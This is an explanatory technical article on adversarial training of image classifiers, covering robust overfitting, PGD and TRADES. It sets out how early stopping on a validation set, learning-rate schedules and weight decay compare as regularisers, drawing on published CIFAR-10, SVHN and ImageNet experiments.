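# Early stopping, weight decay and network architecture as regularisers for adversarial robustness

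## Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs well will often give a wrong answer after someone changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, developers search for such changes throughout training and fit the network to the altered images instead of the originals. If training runs for long enough, the network usually gets worse at resisting attacks on images outside its training set, even as it keeps getting better at resisting attacks on the images inside it. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The regularisation methods they use against it include stopping training early, shrinking the network's weights and changing its structure.

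### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier computes a score for each possible class and outputs the class with the highest score. For an input x that it labels correctly, an adversarial example is another valid input that lies within a fixed distance of x and receives a different label. This distance is the perturbation budget, ε. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses this definition. For images, an input is valid if all its pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

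The limit on an attack depends on how one measures the distance between the original and altered images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value by up to 8 levels at the same time. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance over the whole image, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels has 3,072 values, and an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 spread evenly over them comes to about 2.3 levels each. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a well-known illustration in which a change of this kind turns a network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

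### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. The loss ℓ is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label. Classifiers nearly always use the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in its place the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget. For a training set of n images the objective is

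$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where x_i is an image, y_i its label, δ_i the perturbation and f_θ the network. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: hold the weights fixed and find the change to this one image that does most harm. The outer minimum is the developer's problem: adjust the weights so that even the most harmful change does little. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. Mądry and colleagues state the objective for the whole population of images. A developer has only a finite sample of it, and a small value on the sample guarantees nothing about other images.

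Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the developer attacks the current network to find new perturbations, then moves the weights a small step down the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images. Under the assumptions of Danskin's theorem, a small step down the gradient at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. These assumptions do not strictly hold for networks whose activation functions have kinks, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the training loss still fell steadily.

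### One step of PGD

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation inside the budget and repeats the update

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

Despite its name, projected gradient descent increases the loss here. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same amount, the step size α. The clip then moves any perturbation outside the interval [−ε, ε] to the nearer end.

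Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, the paper that introduced the term robust overfitting, used ε = 8/255 and ten steps of α = 2/255 for most of their ℓ∞ experiments. Take one pixel value of 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, and suppose the random start is +5. The budget allows values from 92 to 108. Four steps might go like this, in units of 1/255:

| Step | Perturbation at start | Sign of gradient | After the move | After clipping | Pixel value |
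|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | + | +7 | +7 | 107 |
| 2 | +7 | + | +9 | +8 | 108 |
| 3 | +8 | + | +10 | +8 | 108 |
| 4 | +8 | − | +6 | +6 | 106 |

The sign can flip, as it does at step 4, because the gradient changes as the other 3,071 values move. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 levels, more than the 16 between the ends of the interval, so the attack can reach either end from any starting point. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255, so a value of 252 can rise by only 3.

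Adversarial training with N-step PGD typically takes about N times as long as ordinary training, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast is better than free*. A faster alternative is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

### Measuring robustness

Clean error is the percentage of unperturbed test images that a network misclassifies. Robust error is the percentage it misclassifies under attack. Many papers give robust accuracy instead, which is 100 minus the robust error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the percentage of images that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so a permitted change can push them across.

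Robust loss, the cross-entropy on adversarial examples, can rise without any change in robust error when a network grows more confident. For example, if a two-class network under attack scores the wrong class at 2 and the right class at 1, the loss is about 1.31. Multiplying both scores by ten raises the loss to about 10, but the network still predicts the same wrong label.

The same sensitivity to scale can make PGD fail. When a network is extremely confident in a correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a published defence for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy gave a robust error of 20.33%, but their full set of attacks gave 59.78%. Any measured robust error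 is a lower bound, since a better attack might find more adversarial examples.

That full set is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a loss that does not change when all the scores grow by a common factor;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
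- Square Attack, which uses random search on the network's outputs and needs no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it found a higher robust error than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack has since become a common way to measure robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 defences.

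### TRADES

Clean and robust error can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates between neighbouring intervals of length ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has 0% clean error but 100% robust error, because every point lies within ε of an interval with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same label has 50% clean error and 50% robust error.

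Their method, TRADES, makes the balance adjustable. It adds to the ordinary loss on clean images a penalty on how much the network's predictions change under attack:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the penalty in this form; Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ instead of β. The TRADES attack compares the network's predictions for the perturbed and clean images, without using the true label. It has to start from a slightly shifted image because the two predictions are identical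 at the original image, where the gradient is zero.

For an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduced robust error from 73.47% to 49.36% under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (slightly below 8/255), but increased clean error from 8.69% to 18.28%.

### Regularisers, explicit and implicit

A regulariser is any part of the training set-up intended to improve results on unseen data. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) sort these techniques into four families, according to whether they act on the data, the architecture, the training process or the loss function. They tested a selection in non-adversarial training on ten datasets, and many did not help. Penalty terms improved results only on numerical data, and batch normalisation only on images.

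An explicit regulariser adds a term λΩ(θ) to the loss, where Ω measures the size or complexity of the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A familiar example is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to penalising the sum of the squared weights.

An implicit regulariser constrains the network through the training procedure, without changing the loss. Rice and colleagues describe early stopping as an old example. The developer evaluates the network on held-out data during training and keeps the weights that perform best, even if the training loss could still fall.

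### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, long training seldom does harm. A large network can reach zero error on its training set, in effect memorising it, and its error on new images still tends to fall or level off. Developers therefore train for as long as is practical. Many save checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way and keep the best, which usually comes from the end of the run. One exception is epoch-wise double descent, which Opperman and colleagues describe. Test error falls, rises around the point where the network first fits its training data perfectly, and then falls again with further training.

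Adversarial training does not follow this pattern. Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, a residual network with many channels in each layer. They started the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten after 100 passes through the training set and again after 150. Shortly after the first drop, the robust test error against 10-step PGD reached its lowest value, 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five passes.

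On 10,000 test images, those 8.2 points mean that the network correctly classifies about 820 fewer images under attack than it once did. Its robust training error kept falling the whole time. Robust overfitting is this combination of rising robust test error and falling robust training error. The best checkpoint is the one with the lowest robust test error during training, and the final checkpoint is the network at the end.

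Clean error did not reveal the robust overfitting, as it fell slightly from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end. Subtracting clean from robust error gives a boundary error of roughly 29% at the best checkpoint and 38% at the end, so the entire increase in robust error came from images that the network still classified correctly without an attack.

These figures somewhat understate robust error, because Rice and colleagues picked the run's best checkpoint by its score on the test set itself, and because PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network from the same paper, they measured a robust error of 46.58%, while the paper had reported 42%. The rise within the run is more reliable, because Rice and colleagues measured both ends of it with the same attack. They found the same pattern on three other image datasets and with ℓ2 budgets.

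### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM can fail in a different way. Wong and colleagues showed that single-step training can work if each perturbation starts from a random point, and they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way to 55% robust error under PGD in six minutes. Without the random start, or with too large a step, the network's robust error under PGD jumped to 100% within a couple of passes through the data, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting, which is distinct from robust overfitting despite the similar name.

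Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around the 23rd epoch, robust test error under FGSM, the attack used in training, fell from 56.5% to 13.3%, while error under PGD, a stronger attack, rose from 59.9% to 100%. FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear across the whole perturbation budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked for this linearity by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.95 before the collapse and 0.05 after it, when a single step no longer produced an effective attack.

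Catastrophic overfitting is overfitting to a weak attack, and a stronger attack reveals it on the training images. Robust overfitting appears under the same attack used in training, but only on test images. It can occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues cut the FGSM step to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting did not occur, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented catastrophic overfitting with a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned, but still lost a little test robustness when they trained for longer.

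Early stopping also works differently against catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting. To catch catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues ran a 5-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images and stopped when robust accuracy suddenly dropped. This yielded a usable but mediocre network from FGSM training without a random start. It had 61.14% robust error and 28.86% clean error, compared with 49.31% and 17.54% for 7-step PGD training in the same fast set-up. Checks on training images cannot detect robust overfitting, so the decision to stop has to be based on images that the network has not trained on.

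The CIFAR-10 run above overfitted despite weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Rice and colleagues tested several other remedies for the loss of robustness in long training and concluded that none of them alone improves significantly on early stopping. Judging that claim requires each remedy's robust error at both the best and final checkpoints, because a regulariser can lower the error at the best checkpoint without reducing the rise that follows.

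## How early stopping on a validation set works

Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick most of their best checkpoints, which makes the reported errors slightly too low. The sounder method is to set aside some of the training images as a validation set, use those to choose the checkpoint, and keep the test set for the final measurement.

### The procedure

For CIFAR-10 it goes like this:

1. Shuffle the 50,000 training images, put 1,000 aside as the validation set and train on the other 49,000. Leave the test set alone.
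2. Train for one epoch (one pass through the training images), attacking each batch as usual.
3. Hold the weights fixed, attack every validation image with PGD and record the robust error.
4. If this is the lowest robust error so far, save the weights over the previous save.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of epochs is over.
6. Load the saved weights, attack the test images once and report the result.

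The attack in step 3 has to start afresh every time, because a perturbation that fooled last epoch's network may not fool this one.

These settings come from *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), the public code and training logs behind the paper. Validation there uses the same 10-step PGD attack as training. The attack used to choose a checkpoint can be weaker than the one used to report results. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) chose checkpoints with 7-step PGD on 500 images, and their baseline's chosen checkpoint still had a much lower AutoAttack error than its final one.

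### Choosing afterwards or halting the run

Rice and colleagues' code runs the full training schedule and saves the best checkpoint along the way, so "early stopping" here means choosing a checkpoint afterwards. In their logs for an 18-layer residual network, one epoch of training takes about 277 seconds and an attack on all 10,000 test images takes about 52 seconds. Attacking 1,000 validation images should therefore take about 5 seconds, or 2% of the epoch. Over 200 epochs, this would add about 17 minutes to 15.4 hours of training.

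The alternative is to halt the run with a patience rule, which ends training once the validation error has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. If the best checkpoint comes four epochs after a learning-rate drop at epoch 100, a patience of ten epochs ends the run after 115 epochs, or about 9 hours. The saving is large, but a patience rule can easily halt too soon. One of the logs, from a run of 110 epochs with a single tenfold drop in the learning rate at epoch 60, gives an example. (The logs count epochs from zero, and all the errors are under 10-step PGD.)

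| Epoch | Learning rate | Robust training error | Robust test error | Robust test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.1 | 55.04% | 52.93% | 1.414 |
| 59 | 0.1 | 53.98% | 52.76% | 1.407 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 47.70% | 48.28% | 1.268 |
| 64 | 0.01 | 43.68% | 47.37% | 1.249 |
| 80 | 0.01 | 39.92% | 49.47% | 1.338 |
| 109 | 0.01 | 36.13% | 51.91% | 1.505 |

The robust test error did not reach a new low between epochs 34 and 59. A patience of 20 epochs would have ended the run at epoch 54 and kept a network with 52.93% robust error, 5.6 points worse than the network the run produced ten epochs later. In another run, with a learning rate that started at 0.3 and dropped at epoch 100, no epoch from 58 to 99 improved on epoch 57.

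The obvious fix is to start counting only after the first drop, but the patience still cannot be too short. In the run that started at 0.3, the error failed to improve for seven epochs in a row after the drop and then fell further, from 49.96% at epoch 106 to 48.71% at epoch 116. A patience of five would have stopped the run before it reached the better network. These figures come from 10,000 test images. A curve from 1,000 validation images is noisier, so it needs a longer patience. If there is enough computing time, finishing the schedule and choosing a checkpoint afterwards is safer. It also leaves a final checkpoint, which is needed to measure how much the network overfitted.

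Checking less often saves little. The run in the table would have lost at most about half a point if its developers had checked only every fifth epoch, as Stutz and colleagues did.

### Why 1,000 images are enough

Rice and colleagues tested the procedure on a pre-activation ResNet-18, a variant of the 18-layer network. The checkpoint chosen using 1,000 validation images had 46.9% robust error on the test set. The lowest test error of any checkpoint was 46.7%, a difference of about 20 of the 10,000 test images. Holding out the validation images from training also seems to have done no visible harm, since the same network and schedule reached 46.7% at best in their tuning experiments too.

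At first sight this is better than such a small sample deserves. If a network's true robust error is p, the error measured on n random images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.469\times 0.531}{1000}}\approx 0.016$$

which is 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval is about 3 points wide on either side, so 1,000 images cannot establish whether a network has 46% or 48% robust error.

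Choosing a checkpoint is an easier task than measuring one, because every checkpoint faces the same 1,000 images. An unusually hard validation set raises the error of all of them together. Only the images on which two checkpoints disagree can affect the comparison. Suppose an attack fools checkpoint A but not B on 60 images, and B but not A on 40. B then looks 2 points better. If b and c are these two shares of the images, the standard error of the difference is

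$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.06+0.04-0.0004}{1000}}\approx 0.010$$

or 1 point, where two separate samples of 1,000 images would have given 2.2.

In Rice and colleagues' Wide ResNet run, the rise in robust test error that early stopping has to avoid was 8.2 points, about five times the standard error of a single measurement. Near the minimum the differences are small, so choosing the wrong epoch adds little error. In the run in the table, every epoch from 60 to 67 had a robust test error between 47.37% and 48.39%, and choosing one of those eight at random would have given an error 0.4 points above the lowest on average.

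The validation error of the chosen checkpoint still underestimates its true error, because it is the smallest of up to 200 noisy measurements and is likely to be low partly by chance. Step 6 therefore reports a new measurement on the test set. The published comparison is also a single run with one split of the data. It shows that 1,000 images can be enough when the curve has a clear minimum and a steep rise after it. With a shallow curve, choosing a checkpoint with the same validation set would be less reliable, but a poor choice would increase the error less.

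### Robust error or robust loss

The paper describes early stopping as computing "a metric" on held-out data. The code uses robust error as this metric, not robust loss, and saves a new checkpoint when the error on the validation set reaches a new low. With 1,000 validation images, the error changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so ties can happen. In a tie, the code keeps the earlier checkpoint.

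Loss is the usual criterion in much of machine learning, but here it could select a different checkpoint than robust error would. Stutz and colleagues found that robust loss overfits more severely than robust error. In their baseline run on CIFAR-10, the robust test loss climbed to around 4, which is worse than the loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, from giving each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10.

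The network misclassifies any single image with a loss above 2.3, because it gives the correct class a probability below 1/10 and must therefore give some other class more than 1/10. A further rise in that image's loss leaves the error count unchanged. Across the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, changes in the average robust loss above about 2.3 had little effect on robust error, but lowering it below 2.3 reduced the error. Most of the excess loss came from test images that the network misclassified, although the loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

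Robust error and robust loss can disagree about which checkpoint is best. Suppose two checkpoints are tested on the same 1,000 validation images under attack. The earlier checkpoint gets 470 wrong with a loss of 2.5 each and 530 right with a loss of 0.5 each, for an average loss of 1.44. The later one gets 460 wrong with a loss of 4 each and 540 right with a loss of 0.3 each, for an average of 2.00. The later checkpoint has lower robust error, but the earlier one has lower robust loss.

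The *robust overfitting* logs come closest to a direct comparison, since they list both robust test error and robust test loss for every epoch. Both reached their minimum at epoch 64 in the run that dropped its learning rate at epoch 60, and at epoch 116 in the run whose learning rate started at 0.3. Either criterion would therefore have selected the same epoch in each run. The loss rose faster after the minimum. In the first run it rose by a fifth between epochs 64 and 109, while the error rose by a tenth. But two runs of one small network are weak evidence, and in both the average loss stayed well below 2.3. In a run like Stutz and colleagues' baseline, the two minima could lie further apart.

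Robust error has two practical advantages over robust loss. It is the quantity the developer will report, and the attack used to measure it can stop on an image as soon as a perturbation changes the label, because the image already counts as an error. A loss measured this way comes out too low, since further steps would have raised it. Stutz and colleagues therefore used AutoAttack, which stops in this way, only for robust error, and estimated robust loss with PGD.

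### The learning-rate schedule

The table shows how closely the best checkpoint follows the drop in learning rate. In the single epoch after the drop, robust test error fell by 4.5 points, about as much as it then regained over the last 45 epochs. Rice and colleagues asked whether a gentler schedule would avoid the problem, and compared five on the same ResNet-18:

- piecewise decay, their default: 0.1, divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150, for 200 epochs;
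- multiple decay: 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs, for 500 epochs;
- linear decay: 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight line down to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 for the last 50;
- cyclic: a straight rise from 0 to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs and a straight fall back to 0 by epoch 200;
- cosine: a smooth curve from 0.1 down to 0 over 200 epochs.

Smoother learning rate schedules gave smoother curves, but the networks still overfitted. The best checkpoint from each of the four alternatives was worse than the best from piecewise decay. The sudden drop in learning rate under piecewise decay seems to produce a brief low in robust error that early stopping can catch and gradual schedules smooth out. Unlike the others, the cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of the run.

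They then varied the default schedule one setting at a time. By default, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 at epoch 100. The figures are the lowest robust test error in each run.

| Setting varied | Results |
|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.06: 47.4%; 0.08: 46.7%; 0.1: 46.7%; 0.3: 48.7%; 0.5: 51.0% |
| Rate after the drop | 0.006: 46.0%; 0.008: 46.1%; 0.01: 46.7%; 0.03: 47.8%; 0.05: 49.3% |
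| Epoch of the drop | 60: 47.4%; 70: 47.3%; 80: 46.9%; 90: 47.3%; 100: 46.7% |

A learning rate that is too high before or after the drop clearly hurts. The epoch of the drop hardly matters, so the network does not need 100 epochs at the high rate to get close to its best result. A lower rate after the drop gains at most 0.7 points, which is not much more than the standard error of 0.5 points for 10,000 images. All of these runs still overfitted after their minimum.

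A training schedule can also replace early stopping if it is short enough to end at about the right time. Rice and colleagues trained a network with FGSM, the single-step attack, for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule with a peak rate of 0.2. The last checkpoint had 53.22% robust error, about as good as the best checkpoint (53.7%) from 200 epochs of FGSM training with piecewise decay. Stutz and colleagues' results suggest that this carries over to training with PGD. With at most four cycles of 30 epochs, their final and early-stopped networks both had an AutoAttack error of 53.6%. The length of the schedule still needs tuning, though. Rice and colleagues report that too few epochs gave a worse network and too many brought robust overfitting back. When they stretched the cyclic schedule to 300 epochs, both the best and the final checkpoint got worse.

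### Stopping without validation data

The simplest way to stop early without a validation set is to fix the stopping point in advance. The public code for TRADES lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends training one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues continued the same schedule to epoch 100, the checkpoint from just after the drop was still the best. They write in the notes to their code that robust error is often lowest one epoch after the drop.

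Stopping after one epoch at the lower learning rate does not always give a robust error close to the minimum. In the run with the drop at epoch 60, it would have given 48.28% robust error, 0.9 points above the minimum. In the run that started at a rate of 0.3, it would have given 53.65%, nearly 5 points above the minimum, because that network kept improving for another 16 epochs. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the rule stops training too late. Rice and colleagues started at a rate of 0.01, and robust overfitting began before any drop in the rate. With an ℓ2 budget, the robust test error was already rising after the ninth epoch.

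A fixed stopping point is therefore safe only for a combination of data, network and schedule that someone has already tested on held-out images. Using fixed stopping points also makes published methods hard to compare. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tabulated the settings of 21 adversarial-training papers. The planned length of training ranged from 30 to 300 epochs, and only two of the papers, those on TRADES and robust overfitting, stopped training early. If a method's developers happened to use a short schedule, part of its advantage may come from the schedule.

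### Stopping the attack early

Two other papers in the same table used "early stopping" in an unrelated sense. They cut short the attack that generates the training examples and did not change the number of epochs. In one version, PGD stops a fixed number of steps, called the tolerance, after an image's predicted label flips, so the network trains on perturbations that only just fool it.

Pang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with ε = 8/255, raising the tolerance by one step at each of two epochs. For each network, they reported the checkpoint with the lowest error under 10-step PGD.

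| Tolerance raised at epochs | Clean error | Robust error (10-step PGD) | Robust error (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack throughout | 17.48% | 46.42% | 51.49% |
| 40 and 70 | 13.48% | 47.35% | 53.4% |
| 40 and 100 | 13.44% | 46.78% | 53.96% |
| 60 and 100 | 14.33% | 47.10% | 54.04% |

Clean error fell by 3 to 4 points. Robust error rose by at most 0.9 points under PGD, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. This is probably because a network trained on milder perturbations learns less about the worst ones, which PGD does not always find.

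A PGD-based validation check works well for ranking checkpoints from one run, which all trained against the same attack. It is therefore a poor guide for choosing between training methods that use attacks of different strength.

Stopping the attack early does not seem to prevent robust overfitting either. Stutz and colleagues tried an extreme version, which did not attack training images that the network already misclassified, and found little to no effect on the rise in robust loss.

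## How much early stopping gains compared with other regularisers

The gain from early stopping is the gap in robust error between a run's final checkpoint and its best one. Other regularisers can rank very differently at those two checkpoints, so the one that helps most without early stopping may not add the most to it.

### Gains by dataset and budget

Rice and colleagues trained networks well past their best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The final errors in the table are averages over the last five epochs, and the clean errors come from the same checkpoints as the robust errors.

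| Dataset | Budget | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Clean error at best | Clean error at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% | 45.9% |
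| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% | 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% | 63.2% |

On the three small-image datasets, early stopping gains 6.6 to 8.2 points with the ℓ∞ budget and 1.2 to 5.7 with the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 attack is milder, judging by its lower errors, and milder attacks seem to cause less overfitting. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), CIFAR-10 networks overfitted much less at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255. The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ run used a Wide ResNet and the other small-image runs used the smaller ResNet-18.

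The two ImageNet rows deserve less weight because Rice and colleagues started from robust ResNet-50 models that other researchers had released and continued training them at a low learning rate. The released ℓ∞ model had a robust error of 66.4%. Further training brought it down to 62.7% at one checkpoint, then up to an average of 85.5%. More training with a well-chosen stopping point therefore gained 3.7 points over the released model. The 22.8-point difference between the later average and that checkpoint comes from training long after the original developers had stopped.

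These runs were also noisy. Over the last five epochs, the ℓ∞ model's robust error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 budget is unclear because Rice and colleagues give it as 76/255 in their table, 128/255 in the text and 3 in the appendix.

Most of the rise in robust error on ImageNet came from images that the networks misclassified even without an attack. Clean error rose by 13.5 points in the ℓ∞ run and 23.1 in the ℓ2 run. Boundary error, which is robust error minus clean error and so counts only the mistakes caused by the attack, rose by 9.3 and 8.7 points, about as much as the 8.7 on CIFAR-10.

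A newer ImageNet experiment has a similar pattern. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser) had a robust error of 77.8% at its best checkpoint and 91.6% at its last, under an ℓ∞ attack on 2,000 validation images. Of that 13.8-point rise, 5.0 points came from clean error and 8.8 from boundary error.

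### Does early stopping make up for TRADES?

When Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, they reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Their code ended training at a fixed point, which in effect was early stopping, although many researchers took the result as a substantial advance on plain PGD training.

Rice and colleagues applied early stopping to plain PGD training too. With the same type of Wide ResNet and the same 20-step attack, the best checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%. Under their own, slightly stronger PGD attack, robust error was 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES. TRADES also overfitted when they ran it on the longer schedule, and its robust error rose from 45.0% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. They concluded that early stopping can match virtually all the recent gains over PGD training.

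Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained Wide ResNets for 200 epochs, some on CIFAR-10 alone and others on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 unlabelled images from the web. They chose each checkpoint by running 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images, so that all methods stopped early in the same way. They then measured robust error on the full test set by combining AutoAttack's strongest attacks with the MultiTargeted attack.

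| Training method | Clean error | Robust error | Clean error, extra images | Robust error, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 15.15% | 49.20% | 9.07% | 41.59% |
| PGD, ε = 9.6/255 | 16.40% | 48.19% | 10.61% | 41.23% |
| TRADES, ε = 8/255 | 17.26% | 48.09% | 11.64% | 40.55% |
| MART, ε = 8/255 | 19.49% | 48.07% | 9.55% | 41.75% |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones. The test budget was 8/255 for all networks, including the one trained at 9.6/255.

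TRADES was better than PGD training by 1.1 points without the extra images and 1.0 with them. This is more than chance would produce, since Gowal and colleagues repeated the PGD baseline ten times and its robust error had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. They trained two networks for every other setting and kept the one with the lower validation error, which favours TRADES by no more than about 0.1 points on average.

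Another result from the same paper helps to explain the disagreement. Under 40-step PGD on the margin loss, which measures how far the best wrong class scores above the right one, PGD training and TRADES were level, with robust errors of 46.13% and 46.15%. TRADES did better only under the stronger combination of attacks. Rice and colleagues had compared the methods under PGD alone, where one would expect them to be level.

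TRADES's lead also came with 2.1 points more clean error. PGD training can make a similar trade-off by using a slightly larger perturbation budget. At 9.6/255, its robust error was within 0.1 points of TRADES, and its clean error was 0.9 points lower. With the extra images, a gap of 0.7 points remained.

Differences in weight decay also complicate the comparison. The TRADES code used 2 × 10⁻⁴, whereas Rice and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with both methods at both values and reported the best checkpoints.

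| Method | Weight decay | Clean error | Robust error (10-step PGD) | Robust error (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.86% | 47.92% | 51.28% |
| TRADES | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 15.50% | 45.40% | 49.06% |
| PGD | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.93% | 43.40% | 47.81% |
| TRADES | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 15.96% | 42.59% | 46.17% |

PGD training with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ beat TRADES with 2 × 10⁻⁴ by 2.0 points under PGD and 1.3 under AutoAttack. This is close to the comparison Rice and colleagues made. When both methods used the same weight decay, TRADES led under AutoAttack by 2.2 points at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.6 at 5 × 10⁻⁴.

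Early-stopped PGD training therefore matched TRADES as published, but TRADES is 1 to 2 points better under a strong attack when both methods use the same settings. That lead is much smaller than the 5.6 points TRADES loses without early stopping.

The choice of attack also affects when to stop training. One of Gowal and colleagues' MART networks had a robust error of 28.92% under 20-step PGD but 39.37% under their stronger attacks. They recommend using a strong attack on the validation set too, since a weak one can lead to choosing a checkpoint that only looks robust.

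### Early stopping against five other remedies

Rice and colleagues then tested five common remedies for overfitting on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

- an ℓ1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss and pushes many weights towards zero;
- an ℓ2 penalty, which is weight decay in penalty form;
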